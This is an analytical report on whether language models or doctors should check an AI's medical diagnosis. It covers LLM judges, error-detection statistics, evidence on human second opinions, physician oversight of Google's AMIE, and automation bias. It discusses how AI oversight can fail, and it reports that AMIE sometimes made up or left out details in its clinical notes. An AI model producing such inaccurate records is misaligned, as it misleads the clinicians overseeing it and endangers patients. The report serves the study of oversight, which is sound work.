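# Can a second language model replace a second doctor in checking a diagnosis?

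## What a second check on a diagnosis does

A large language model (LLM, or simply "model") is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language. Given a patient's notes, it can name the disease that fits them best. Models, like doctors, are sometimes wrong, and medicine has long dealt with such errors by having a second person check the diagnosis. When a model makes the first diagnosis, it is an open question whether a doctor has to check it or a second model can.

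A man of 60 comes to an emergency department short of breath. A nurse records his age, complaint, pulse, blood pressure and a few lines of history. A language model reads the record and lists pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, as the most likely diagnosis. If that is right, he needs blood thinners soon, but they could kill him if the cause is instead a stomach ulcer that has been bleeding for a week. Nobody knows yet which it is. In this report, the first answer is the model's diagnosis, and the verifier is the person or system that decides whether to accept it.

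In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of case with real records. They gave the notes of 79 randomly selected patients from a Boston hospital's emergency department to OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced internists. At triage, when the notes are thinnest, the model's list of up to five diseases included the right diagnosis or a very close one in 65.8% of cases, compared with 54.4% and 48.1% for the doctors. (The version published in *Science* in April 2026 has 76 cases and, according to the medical news service epocrates, 67.1% for the model compared with 50.0–55.3% for the doctors.) Two other doctors determined the right diagnosis by reading each patient's entire record, including follow-up visits. A verifier in the emergency department cannot do that because most of that record does not exist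 yet.

### Three claims about who should check

One claim is that a doctor's check is impractical or redundant. It is said to be impractical because there are too many cases. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a single vendor whose software drafts notes for more than a million patient encounters a week. In *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED* (Marks, Gibney and colleagues, 2026), emergency doctors timed themselves reviewing records for missed diagnoses and took a median of five minutes a case. At that pace, a million cases would take about 83,000 hours, the full working week of some 2,000 doctors. The check is said to be redundant because of results like the Boston one. If the model already does better than doctors on the same notes, a doctor who overrules it may do more harm than good, and o1 is by now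 an old model.

The opposing claim is that a human second opinion is the natural check. Doctors already consult one another about hard cases, and a doctor can go to the bedside, press on the patient's stomach and ask about the colour of his stools.

The last claim is that an automated check can be acceptable if it meets stated conditions. Abou Mrad and colleagues ask for two kinds of evidence before anyone trusts a model that checks clinical text. The model should meet preset thresholds for detecting clinically important errors, and independent reviewers should measure how many errors remain in the texts it passed. American regulators have not settled on conditions. Abou Mrad and colleagues note that the Food and Drug Administration asks how to evaluate a machine-based supervisor in its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.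 The agency's page for the paper describes it as neither draft nor final guidance.

### Verifying, grading and giving a second opinion

People use the word "checking" for three different jobs, and evidence about one of them often turns up in arguments about another.

Verifying a diagnosis means deciding whether it should stand for a particular patient, before anyone knows the truth. *VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) lists what a careful reasoner must do with a proposed diagnosis: check the key evidence, rule out alternatives, resolve contradictions, consider useful tests, and justify stopping there. For the breathless man, this would include asking whether a low blood count fits with a clot in the lung. Cao and Chen also note that a diagnosis can be correct for the wrong reasons, so a verifier can find faulty reasoning behind an answer that should stand.

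Grading means scoring a system's answers, usually over many cases, to find out how good the system is. For diagnoses, the grader normally has a reference answer, the diagnosis that the study takes as correct. A model that grades against written criteria is called an LLM judge, and it can grade well. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,217 scores that physicians had given to answers in earlier studies, then had models score the same answers. On the Boston emergency cases, the best model agreed with the physicians' scores 91% of the time, and physicians agreed with each other 88% of the time. On questions about managing patients, the figures were 84% and 95%, and no off-the-shelf model matched the physicians on all five tasks. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), an automated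 grader matched the majority of three physicians on 94.5% of 1,296 yes-or-no judgements, while single physicians matched their colleagues on 92.3%.

A second opinion is a fresh assessment of the same patient by another clinician, who may take a new history, examine the patient or order tests. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) stress in *AI Consilium* that, besides confirming or replacing the diagnosis, it can reveal missing or contradictory information and change the treatment. Sometimes nobody can establish afterwards which of the two opinions was right. Researchers use the term more loosely. Brodeur and colleagues called their doctors' lists of possible diagnoses second opinions, though the doctors saw only the notes that the model saw and never met the patients. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of machine learning, noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating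 performance of a large language model* that the task was to write such lists, which differs from making decisions in real time or managing a patient.

### Why a good grader can be a poor verifier

A judge that has a reference answer mostly has to decide whether two phrases mean the same disease. Without one, it has to work out the diagnosis, or at least enough of it to see that something is wrong.

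Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, measured how much a language model's judgments worsen when it can't see the correct answer, although their questions were about solar cells. Claude Opus 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, judged 4,530 answers to 755 questions, once with the correct answer beside each and once without. A program had computed the correct answers from a database. With the correct answer, the model accepted 0.1% of the wrong answers and rejected 2.3% of the right ones. Without it, the model accepted 11.1% of the wrong answers and rejected 30.7% of the right ones. It also accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from one system that queried the database when it judged them without the correct answer.

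The size of that gap should not carry over to medicine. Many of the questions required a count or a median across many published studies, which no reader can confirm by looking, whereas someone checking a diagnosis at least has the patient's notes. Still, the judge hardly improved when Han and colleagues gave it the passages that the answering systems had retrieved. It accepted 8.9% of wrong answers and rejected 33.2% of right ones. Because these mistakes nearly cancelled out, its estimate of overall accuracy was 20.8%, close to the true figure of 20.4%. The judge was therefore useful for estimating average accuracy but not for checking a particular answer.

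*The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports a similar result in medicine. Several models scored how verifiable the citations were in answers about rare diseases. When the models had no record of which citations existed and what they were about, they agreed with one another slightly less than expected by chance. The paper concludes that such scores measure how plausible a citation looks.

A model judging an answer without a reference can use its own answer as one, but this helps only if its own answer is right. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) tested this by having models answer each question before judging. They became better at spotting wrong answers when their own answer was correct, but got worse when it was wrong, because correct answers then conflicted with their reference.

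### Counting what a verifier catches

A verifier's sensitivity is the share of wrong first answers that it flags as wrong. Its false alarm rate is the share of correct first answers that it flags as wrong. A wrong first answer that it passes is a missed error.

A verifier's sensitivity means little without its false alarm rate, since a verifier that flags everything catches every error. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran an LLM judge on 300 medical texts, about half of which contained an error that physicians had labelled. When they added an instruction to check for completeness, the share of errors the judge caught rose from 87.8% to 96.8%, but its false alarm rate also rose, from 52.8% to 72.9%. When they held the false alarm rate at 10%, the judge caught the same share of errors with and without the added instruction.

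Overall agreement with doctors is no better as a single measure. Abou Mrad and colleagues construct an example with 100 notes, five of them unsafe. One judge passes all 100, missing the five unsafe ones. Another flags all five but also flags five safe notes. Both agree with the clinicians on 95 notes. Something similar happened with real records when Marks and colleagues tested six models on emergency visits. GPT-5 mini agreed most closely with individual physicians but found the fewest missed diagnoses.

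Now suppose a model gives 1,000 first answers and 100 of them are wrong. A verifier with 70% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate flags 70 of the 100 wrong answers and 45 of the 900 correct ones. It misses 30. If a doctor then resolves every flagged case correctly, only those 30 errors remain, and the error rate has fallen from 10% to 3%. At 40% sensitivity, with the same rate of false alarms, the result is a good deal less impressive:

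| Of 1,000 first answers, 100 of them wrong | 70% sensitivity | 40% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 70 | 40 |
| Correct answers flagged | 45 | 45 |
| Missed errors | 30 | 60 |
| Error rate if every flag leads to the right answer | 3% | 6% |

More than half of the weaker verifier's flags are false alarms, so the doctor who receives them has some reason to stop taking them seriously.

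These numbers are assumptions, and the 10% is probably too low in some settings. In the Boston cases, the model's list contained nothing close to the right diagnosis for about 34% of patients at triage and 20% at admission. The arrangement is still attractive because it saves doctors time. At five minutes a case, a doctor could check the 115 flagged records in under ten hours, while checking all 1,000 would take 83.

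The assumption that does the most work is that every flag leads to the right answer. A flag by itself corrects nothing. Let *r* be the share of flagged wrong answers that the follow-up puts right, and *d* the share of flagged correct answers that it spoils. With the stronger verifier, the number of errors left among the 1,000 is

30 + 70 × (1 − *r*) + 45 × *d*.

If the follow-up fixes 80% of the flagged wrong answers and spoils 10% of the flagged correct ones, 48.5 errors remain on average, so the error rate ends near 5%. If the follow-up is no better than a coin toss (*r* and *d* are both one half), the rate ends at 8.75%. With the weaker verifier and the same coin-toss follow-up, it ends at 10.25%, slightly worse than with no check. If the doctor who receives the flag always sides with the first model, out of haste or automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion against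 the evidence), *r* and *d* are both zero and the rate stays at 10%.

Studies of advice therefore need to count both the wrong diagnoses that are corrected and the correct ones that are lost. *ROUNDS* (2026), a test of how models revise their diagnoses after advice, counts these separately and divides the losses into cases where the model changed to a wrong diagnosis and cases where it refused to answer.

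In ordinary use, nobody sees the errors a check misses, because only flagged cases get a second look. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) audited the medical claims that a verifier had flagged. This audit could not show how many incorrect claims the verifier had accepted, so a clinical expert also reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts.

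### Four properties of a verifier

Sensitivity and false alarms describe how a verifier performed on a particular set of cases. Four properties of a verifier, whether a doctor or a model, help explain that performance or matter in addition to it.

Competence is the ability to get a given kind of case right, and it can vary a lot between kinds. In the study by Marks and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 86% of the missed diagnoses among patients who went home, then returned and were admitted within 72 hours. It flagged 56% among patients who went to an ordinary ward and needed intensive care within a day. Each group contained only about 20 missed diagnoses, so the percentages are imprecise, but a hospital would be unwise to assume that the 86% rate applies to every kind of case.

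A verifier also needs to make different errors from the first model. If both tend to mistake slow bleeding for a clot, the second will approve the first one's mistake, and their agreement will wrongly seem to confirm the diagnosis.

New information can make up for a considerable lack of skill. A junior doctor with a blood count might settle the breathless man's case when a professor with only the triage notes would have been misled. Whether a checker has new information depends more on how the check is set up than on who does it. A model that can request a blood test and wait for the result gets information that a doctor reading the same screen as the model would not have.

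Finally, someone has to be responsible for the result. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, the FDA's discussion paper treats risk as rising with the software's autonomy and with the consequences of a wrong output. In the paper, the FDA also expects the manufacturer to evaluate the finished device, even when another company built the underlying model. That duty covers testing the product, but not who is responsible if a second model approves the wrong diagnosis and the breathless man is given blood thinners.

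## What a second doctor adds

A second doctor can gather new information by examining the patient. Suppose one examines the man who is short of breath. She asks about his medicines again, in different words, and he remembers the ibuprofen he has been taking for his knee. He winces when she presses on his stomach. She orders a blood count to help show whether he has lost much blood, and a scan of the vessels in his lungs, which should show a clot if there is one. The triage notes contained none of this, so someone who read only the notes could at best have guessed at it.

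Wasserman's *Getting a Second Opinion*, a patient guide in the MSD Manual, advises people to see the second doctor in person and be examined. The second doctor will often want the actual scans and tissue samples as well as the reports. The guide also advises against choosing a close associate of the first doctor, since the two may share a perspective.

### Where changed diagnoses come from

Much of what second doctors find, though, is already in the patient's file. In *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology*, Lipitz-Snyderman, Chimonas and colleagues (2023) had specialists review the records of 120 patients who came to Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer centre, with a diagnosis and treatment plan from elsewhere. In 13 cases, the centre changed the diagnosis in a way that the reviewers estimated led to better treatment. Five changes came from rereading scans from other hospitals.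 Four more, all in the group with myeloma (a cancer of the bone marrow) or its precursors, came from considering the existing scans, tissue samples and laboratory results together. Only the remaining four required a new biopsy (three cases) or a physical examination (one case).

So in nine of the 13 cases, the second doctors needed expertise and the original material more than they needed to see the patient. The sample is small, and cancer patients tend to have extensive records. The breathless man has almost none, so the examination and the blood count probably matter much more for him.

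Rereading the original scans also helps a good deal in breast imaging. *Repeat Breast Ultrasound Demonstrates Utility with Added Cancer Detection* cites figures by *Whorms and colleagues* from a cancer centre where specialists reread scans from other hospitals. The specialists disagreed with the first reading in 16% of cases, changed the patient's management in 7% and found additional cancers in 4%. A verifier who sees only the written report of a scan cannot make such corrections.

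New tests help only if someone picks the right ones. Burger, Westerink and Vrijsen (2020), in *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine*, studied the records of 173 patients who came to a university clinic in Utrecht for a second opinion, most often because of fatigue or abdominal pain. The doctors ran routine blood tests on 148 patients, and an earlier doctor had already done so for 89% of them. Abnormal results helped to establish a diagnosis in 4% of the 148. Tissue samples helped in 24% of the 25 patients who had them. The Utrecht doctors' most common new diagnosis was a trapped nerve in the abdominal wall, which doctors elsewhere often miss. Burger and colleagues think their internists found it because they knew to look for it.

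### How often the second opinion differs

Payne, Singh and colleagues (2014), in *Patient-Initiated Second Opinions*, screened 1,342 abstracts and found only seven articles that reported how far first and second opinions agreed. The second opinion typically confirmed the first, but between 10% and 62% of second opinions, depending on the study, led to a major change in diagnosis, treatment or prognosis. Treatment advice changed more often than the diagnosis did.

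The largest set of cases comes from a national programme in the United States that offered employees free second opinions. Its specialists worked from patients' complete medical records, so their work was more like a careful file review than a bedside visit. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* (Jahanzeb, 2026) reports that, among 6,791 patients, the diagnosis changed for 14.8% and the treatment for 37.4%. Among the programme's patients with cancer or blood disease, the figures were 5.1% and 27.0%.

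The rate of confirmation was far lower at the Mayo Clinic. *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (Van Such, Lohr and colleagues, 2017) compared the referral diagnosis with the final one for 286 patients whom primary care practices had referred there. In *Second opinion for degenerative spinal conditions*, a rehabilitation physician and an orthopaedic surgeon jointly reassessed 485 patients after another surgeon had diagnosed them.

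| Patients | Same diagnosis | Clarified or refined | Different diagnosis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,791 in the US national programme | 57% | 17% | 15% | Greenfield and colleagues |
| 286 referred to the Mayo Clinic | 12% | 66% | 21% | Van Such and colleagues |
| 485 with spinal complaints | 53% | not separated | 47% | *Second opinion for degenerative spinal conditions* |
| 26 who came to Utrecht with a diagnosis | 58% | not separated | 8% | Burger and colleagues |

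The first row comes from *Patient-initiated second medical consultations* (Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues, 2021), a later review of 33 studies. In Utrecht, the remaining third of patients ended without an established diagnosis.

Much of the spread in results relates to what the first doctor was trying to do. A family doctor who refers a patient with a provisional diagnosis has not made a mistake if a specialist later makes it more precise, as happened with two thirds of the Mayo patients. Mayo Clinic announced that as many as 88% of patients go home with a new or refined diagnosis, but that figure includes this group. For checking a diagnosis, the 21% who received a different diagnosis is the more useful figure. In Utrecht, by contrast, the second doctors had about the same expertise and equipment as the first, and they replaced only two of 26 existing diagnoses.

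### Changed diagnoses and corrected ones

Changing a diagnosis corrects it only if the second doctor is right. Payne and colleagues found that researchers had generally not followed patients for long enough to know whether the second doctor was right. The evidence was not much better in the later review by Greenfield and colleagues. None of its 33 studies had a control group, and none examined whether second opinions had unintended consequences.

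The rate of change therefore includes both errors that the check corrects and correct diagnoses that it makes wrong, which the first section treated separately. Suppose second doctors change 15 of 100 diagnoses. If 12 of the changes correct an error and three replace a right diagnosis with a wrong one, nine more patients end up with the right diagnosis. If the split is eight and seven, only one more does. A study that counts only changes would report 15% in both cases.

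Second opinions can also lead to either less or more treatment. At Memorial Sloan Kettering, among the 42 patients whom the reviewers expected to benefit, the second opinion removed or reduced surgery for 21 and added or extended it for six. In a survey of men with prostate cancer that Jahanzeb reviews, 71% of urologists' recommendations favoured surgery at the first opinion and 91% at the second, an increase that included men with low-risk disease. Both groups of doctors may have been right, since the cancers differ. But the Memorial Sloan Kettering reviewers were judging their own hospital's advice, and they estimated its effects without following up the patients.

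The patients are also a selected group. People who seek second opinions tend to be better educated and better off than those who don't, according to Greenfield and colleagues, and many have a problem that the first doctor could not explain. In Utrecht, 147 of the 173 patients arrived without any diagnosis. Who asks for the second opinion can matter too. Jahanzeb cites a study of prostate biopsies in which the diagnosis changed in 41.4% of cases when a urologist had asked and in 25.0% when the patient had. A doctor who checked every diagnosis a model made would see mostly ordinary cases, with fewer mistakes to find, so the 10% to 62% in the review by Payne and colleagues is not an estimate of how often that doctor would find a mistake.

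Better evidence comes from cases with a reference answer. *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions* (Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues, 2016) used the diagnoses that 115 pathologists had given for 240 breast biopsies to simulate different ways of getting an independent second opinion. When every biopsy got one, the share of wrong classifications fell from 24.7% to about 18%, according to Cutler and Kolter's summary of the study, so almost three quarters of the errors remained. The second opinion helped whether or not the first pathologist felt confident, which counts against seeking one only when the first reader is unsure.

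### Pooling doctors who read the same case

Those pathologists had no patient to examine. The improvement came from a second person looking at the same slide and making partly different mistakes. Breast screening programmes rely on the same effect when they have two radiologists read each mammogram.

Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, measured the effect for diagnosis in general. They used 1,572 teaching cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students write up cases and solve one another's. Each participant worked alone and ranked the possible diagnoses. To pool the lists, they gave each participant's first diagnosis a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, added up the weights for each disease, and kept the three diseases with the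 highest totals.

If one doctor lists clot, heart failure and pneumonia for the breathless man, in that order, and another lists bleeding ulcer, clot and heart failure, each diagnosis scores 1 divided by its rank on each list. The clot scores 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, the ulcer 1, heart failure 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.83, and pneumonia 1/3 = 0.33. The top three on the pooled list therefore include the ulcer, which the first doctor did not list, and leave out pneumonia.

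In Barnett and colleagues' study, individuals had the right diagnosis among their top three in 62.5% of cases. When answers were pooled, pairs had it in about 75% and groups of nine in 85.6%. Specialists working alone solved 66.3% of cases in their own field, while pairs of doctors from other fields solved 77.7%. Blanchard, Herzog and Kämmer (2024), in *Collective intelligence increases diagnostic accuracy*, found something similar in general practice, where the diagnosis that most members of a group chose was right more often than the most senior member's. Barnett and colleagues also cite earlier work, some of it by Ralf Kurvers and co-authors, in which pooling improved the reading of medical images.

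The result for pairs also gives a rough idea of how much doctors' errors overlap. If two doctors each list the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time and their errors are unrelated, at least one should list it in 1 − 0.375² = 86% of cases. The pairs' pooled lists included it in 75%. Part of the gap arises because a pooled list holds only three of the pair's up to six diagnoses. The rest is probably due to cases that are hard for everyone, where a second doctor helps least. The gain from combining doctors with models also depends on how much their errors overlap.

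These numbers warrant caution because nearly 80% of the participants were students or doctors in training, and because teaching cases are tidier than real ones, since the writer has already picked out the findings that matter. Pooling also produces a longer list of possible diagnoses rather than a single answer, so someone still has to decide whether the man gets a blood thinner.

### Anchoring, disagreement and scarcity

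The doctors on Human Dx could not see one another's answers. In a hospital, the second doctor usually knows the first diagnosis and may anchor on it, which means they start from it and adjust too little.

Elmore also led a randomised study of this with skin biopsies. Pathologists diagnosed the same cases in two phases. In the second phase, they were told another doctor's diagnosis for a random subset of the cases. That diagnosis was always more or less severe than the pathologist's own first-phase diagnosis, according to University of Washington Biostatistics. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Potential dangers of first diagnoses* reports that the pathologists shifted towards the other doctor's diagnosis.

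In *Do First Opinions Affect Second Opinions?*, Vashitz, Pliskin and colleagues (2012) gave orthopaedic surgeons and neurologists questionnaires about eight hypothetical cases and found that an earlier opinion swayed them in some cases but not in others. They also point out that an earlier opinion can contain useful information. In a blind check, the verifier reaches a diagnosis before seeing the first answer and can then compare the two. This keeps most of the verifier's independence and most of the benefit of the earlier opinion, but it takes more time because the verifier has to work through the whole case.

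Even a second doctor who notices a disagreement may not mention it, out of courtesy. Jahanzeb describes interviews with 26 Dutch cancer and blood specialists, who avoided mentioning minor discrepancies to patients to protect their relationship with the referring doctor. A second doctor who does this knowingly lets an error pass and is recorded as agreeing with the first.

When doctors do disagree openly, a third doctor or a decisive test may settle the matter, but the two opinions alone cannot. In the spinal study, the second team confirmed only 36 of 99 diagnoses of a pinched nerve in the neck. Among the patients whose trouble it thought did not come from the spine, it most often found muscle pain. A German specialist quoted in *Physicians' Perspectives on the Implementation of the Second Opinion Directive in Germany* worried that with two conflicting opinions "the patient cannot judge who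 is right".

Most patients never get a second opinion. Jahanzeb reports that 1.6% of more than 2.6 million Japanese cancer patients sought one. In a Japanese hospital survey, however, 79% of patients said they would be willing to. In a German survey, 94% of patients wanted the option, but only 20% knew they had it. In Australia and the United States, people without insurance were less likely to get a second opinion. *Obtaining a second opinion is a neglected source of health care inequalities* (Benbassat, 2019) treats this as a problem of fairness, since patients are widely held to have a right to one.

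Waiting for a second opinion can also harm patients. The patients in Utrecht who got a diagnosis waited a median of 64 days for it after their first visit. One of the New York patients bled from a tumour and needed a transfusion while the second opinion delayed treatment. The breathless man can wait perhaps an hour, and at night there may be no other doctor to ask. If his only alternative to an automated check is no check, then the automated check should be compared with no check rather than with an ideal second opinion.

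### The argument from responsibility

One argument for keeping a doctor does not depend on how many errors the doctor catches. Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard made it in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2026, and UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) quotes from it at length. They grant that AI can already match or exceed doctors at making diagnoses from written cases and records, but they are concerned about what comes after the diagnosis.

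Suppose the breathless man does have a clot, but also had a bleeding ulcer last year. The standard treatment could save him or make him bleed again, and which risk to take depends partly on what he cares about. Trials may have included few patients like him. Parsons and Rodman argue that in such cases a good doctor will often depart from the technically correct answer, and that someone has to be responsible for doing so. They describe the clinician's lasting role as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty". AI can improve the information behind the decision, but it cannot take responsibility for the result. A doctor who has that responsibility, and who expects to see the patient again, weighs the options differently from a system that loses nothing if the patient does badly.

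This argument doesn't depend on doctors being more accurate than models, so a more accurate model wouldn't weaken it. For the same reason, the argument doesn't support the idea that a doctor is better at spotting a wrong diagnosis. It is also mainly about choosing treatment, where there may be no single right answer, whereas whether the man has a clot is a question of fact.

The natural reply is that a person can be responsible for a decision without being the one who finds errors in the information behind it. A surgeon who removes a tumour is responsible for the operation, even though a pathologist read the biopsy and a machine counted the blood cells. Rodman himself described a similar case in a STAT article with Manrai. A mother whose son was in chronic pain, and had seen 17 physicians without getting a diagnosis, gave his MRI reports and history to ChatGPT. It suggested tethered cord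 syndrome, a condition of the spinal cord. A neurosurgeon confirmed the diagnosis, operated, and took responsibility for the operation.

Parsons and Rodman answer that ownership is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in the outcome. A doctor who signs off hundreds of diagnoses a day without thinking about them will be blamed when one is wrong, but that doesn't help the patient. This seems right, and it limits what the reply can establish. The doctor who prescribes the blood thinner doesn't have to be the one who noticed the low blood count, but she needs to know whether a person or program looked for bleeding and how often that kind of check misses it. She also needs enough time and authority to withhold the drug.

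The claim about having a stake is weaker. Parsons and Rodman assume that a stake improves decisions, and it may well do so when the doctor could lose the patient's trust. But the Dutch specialists who kept quiet about small discrepancies had a stake in their relationship with a colleague, and it made them worse at reporting errors.

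## Whether a doctor can usefully check a model's diagnosis

A doctor who takes responsibility for a model's diagnosis needs some reason to believe it, and the obvious way to get one is to check it herself. People who think she shouldn't bother give two arguments, which they often treat as one. The first is that a model can produce more diagnoses than doctors have the time or attention to check. If so, quicker reviews or more doctors would help. The second is that the model is better at diagnosis, so the doctor has nothing to add. If that is right, more checking would do no good, and every extra hour doctors spent overruling the model would do some harm.

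### The time a review takes

The emergency doctors in the study by Marks and colleagues spent five minutes on each record. At that pace, one doctor gets through about 100 cases in a long day. Working out a fresh diagnosis takes longer. In a trial described below, doctors spent ten to twelve minutes on each written case, even with a model's help. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies that measured time and found no overall saving when clinicians worked with a language model.

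One way to save time is to let the model do the slow part of the visit, the interview, and leave only the decision to the doctor. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested this with a version of AMIE, Google's research system for medical conversations. They call it guardrailed AMIE, and it works as follows:

1. The model interviews the patient by text chat. It asks general questions until it has a provisional list of diagnoses, then more pointed ones to tell them apart.
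2. A second program screens each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain a diagnosis or advice for that patient.
3. The model writes a medical note with the history, the findings, its proposed diagnoses and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient.
4. A doctor, who need not be online during the chat, reads the note beside the transcript and edits what she likes. She then approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

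Actors played the patients in 60 scripted scenarios. Each scenario ran three times, once with guardrailed AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers had to follow the same rule against giving advice. More experienced doctors then oversaw the cases without knowing who had taken the history, and a third group of doctors graded the notes before and after the overseers' edits.

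Overseeing AMIE took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study, so a doctor could deal with five patients in the time three would otherwise need. That would help a crowded clinic, but it is far too small a gain to cover a million encounters a week. Stutz and Harris (2025) report in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* that the overseers found the work mentally demanding and that AMIE's long notes slowed them down.

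| Who took the history | Right diagnosis listed first | Combined work rated favourably | Cases where the overseer's edits improved the diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrailed AMIE | 81.7% | 68.3% | 4 of 60 |
| Early-career doctors | 53.3% | 35.0% | 12 of 60 |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 63.3% | 43.3% | 10 of 60 |

AMIE with an overseeing doctor did best, but this seems to be mostly due to AMIE. The overseers' edits improved its diagnoses in four cases and made them worse in 13. The graders also judged the overseer's decision to be good in only half of AMIE's cases, compared with 40% or less when a person had taken the history.

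The overseers have some excuses. Vedadi and colleagues point out that the pattern could be a form of regression towards the mean, in which unusually high scores tend to be lower the next time, whatever happens in between. Many edits only shortened the text, for instance by cutting the model's reasons for its diagnoses, and a grader may have preferred the longer version. Nobody had trained the overseers for the job, and several complained that they could not contact the patient. AMIE sometimes made up or left out details in its notes (in one case it left out a pain in the upper right abdomen and then argued against an inflamed gallbladder), and the overseers consistently corrected these errors. They were less good at improving a diagnosis that the model had drawn from an accurate history.

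Doctors' edits can improve a model's draft when the model alone is no better than the doctors alone. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* tested this with explanations of end-of-life care, which health professionals rated for medical validity. An estimated 85% of the ratings for revised drafts were 4 or higher, compared with 65% for doctors' own texts and 53% for the model's unedited drafts. However, the study tested written explanations, and explaining is a different task from diagnosing.

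### Supervising every conversation

A stricter arrangement has a doctor watch the model as it works. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) did this with real patients in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. At a primary care clinic in Boston, 100 people chatted with the model, AMIE, up to five days before their urgent care appointments. AMIE took their history and named possible diagnoses for them to discuss with their doctor.

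An internist watched all of each chat over a shared screen. These supervisors were told to stop the chat if they saw a risk that patients would harm themselves or others, serious distress, potential for clinical harm, or a request to end the session. Afterwards they stayed on the call to answer questions and correct mistakes. They never had to stop a chat, but they made remarks to the patient in three. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and the third corrected AMIE's error of treating a past operation as upcoming.

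Doctors gave their full attention to 100 conversations and made three small interventions. None of the conversations had to be stopped, but zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so supervision may still be useful. At a rate of 3%, a million conversations would include 30,000 that should have been stopped. The patients were also at lower risk than most, because clinic staff had already sent emergencies elsewhere and the researchers had excluded known pregnancies and mental health complaints.

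The study also provides little evidence about whether a live supervisor would catch a wrong diagnosis. AMIE's first choice matched the final diagnosis for 55 of 98 patients, and its full list included the final diagnosis for 88. No supervisor stopped the chat in any of the 43 cases where the first choice was wrong. That was reasonable, because the supervisors' job was to watch for danger and every patient was about to see a doctor.

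That doctor was supposed to have read the transcript as a second check. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, the clinic's doctors said they had not had a chance to read the transcript or its summary before the appointment. The researchers blame this on staff having to email the documents, and expect a link to the clinic's record system to fix it. Even so, more than a quarter of the planned reviews did not happen, although the participants knew they were in a study.

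Alan, a telehealth company, assigns each conversation with its chatbot Mo to a general practitioner, who has to rate every reply within 15 minutes. Vedadi and colleagues argue that such schemes can grow only as fast as the supply of doctors, so they let the overseer work after the chat has ended.

### Attention when errors are rare

A model becomes harder to check as it gets more accurate. Suppose only 10 of its 1,000 diagnoses are wrong. At five minutes a case, a doctor reviewing them would see one error about every eight hours. If she catches 70% of the errors, she corrects one about every 12 hours. If she also questions 5% of the right answers, she raises about seven false alarms for each error she catches. These figures are hypothetical, and they leave out any decline in her attention. Psychologists studying radar operators in the 1940s found that people watching for rare events tend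 to miss more of them as time passes.

A hospital may have to keep a doctor overseeing the model even if checking its diagnoses is hard, because the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly planned oversight can create an illusion of control, in which someone is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do it. They argue that a person can catch errors only if the errors are detectable, the person is able to detect them, and the available intervention works. They also count monitoring a system's performance over many cases as oversight, so a doctor can oversee the model without reading every answer.

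Seeing the model's answer makes errors harder to detect. The clearest numbers come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

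| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions didn't come from a real AI product, so the experiment measures how people respond to advice they believe comes from one. A real product that was wrong 30% of the time would probably not stay in use for long. With a more accurate one, radiologists would have fewer chances to learn to distrust it, so it isn't obvious that the effect would be smaller in practice.

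The effect does not seem to be confined to images such as mammograms, even though a written diagnosis gives the reader more to argue with. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a current language model showed automation bias even when the model was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals. Correct advice made them much more likely to decide correctly, and incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. According to the same review, people defer more when an answer is harder to verify, and showing them the system's reasons doesn't reliably help and can even increase their trust in a wrong recommendation.

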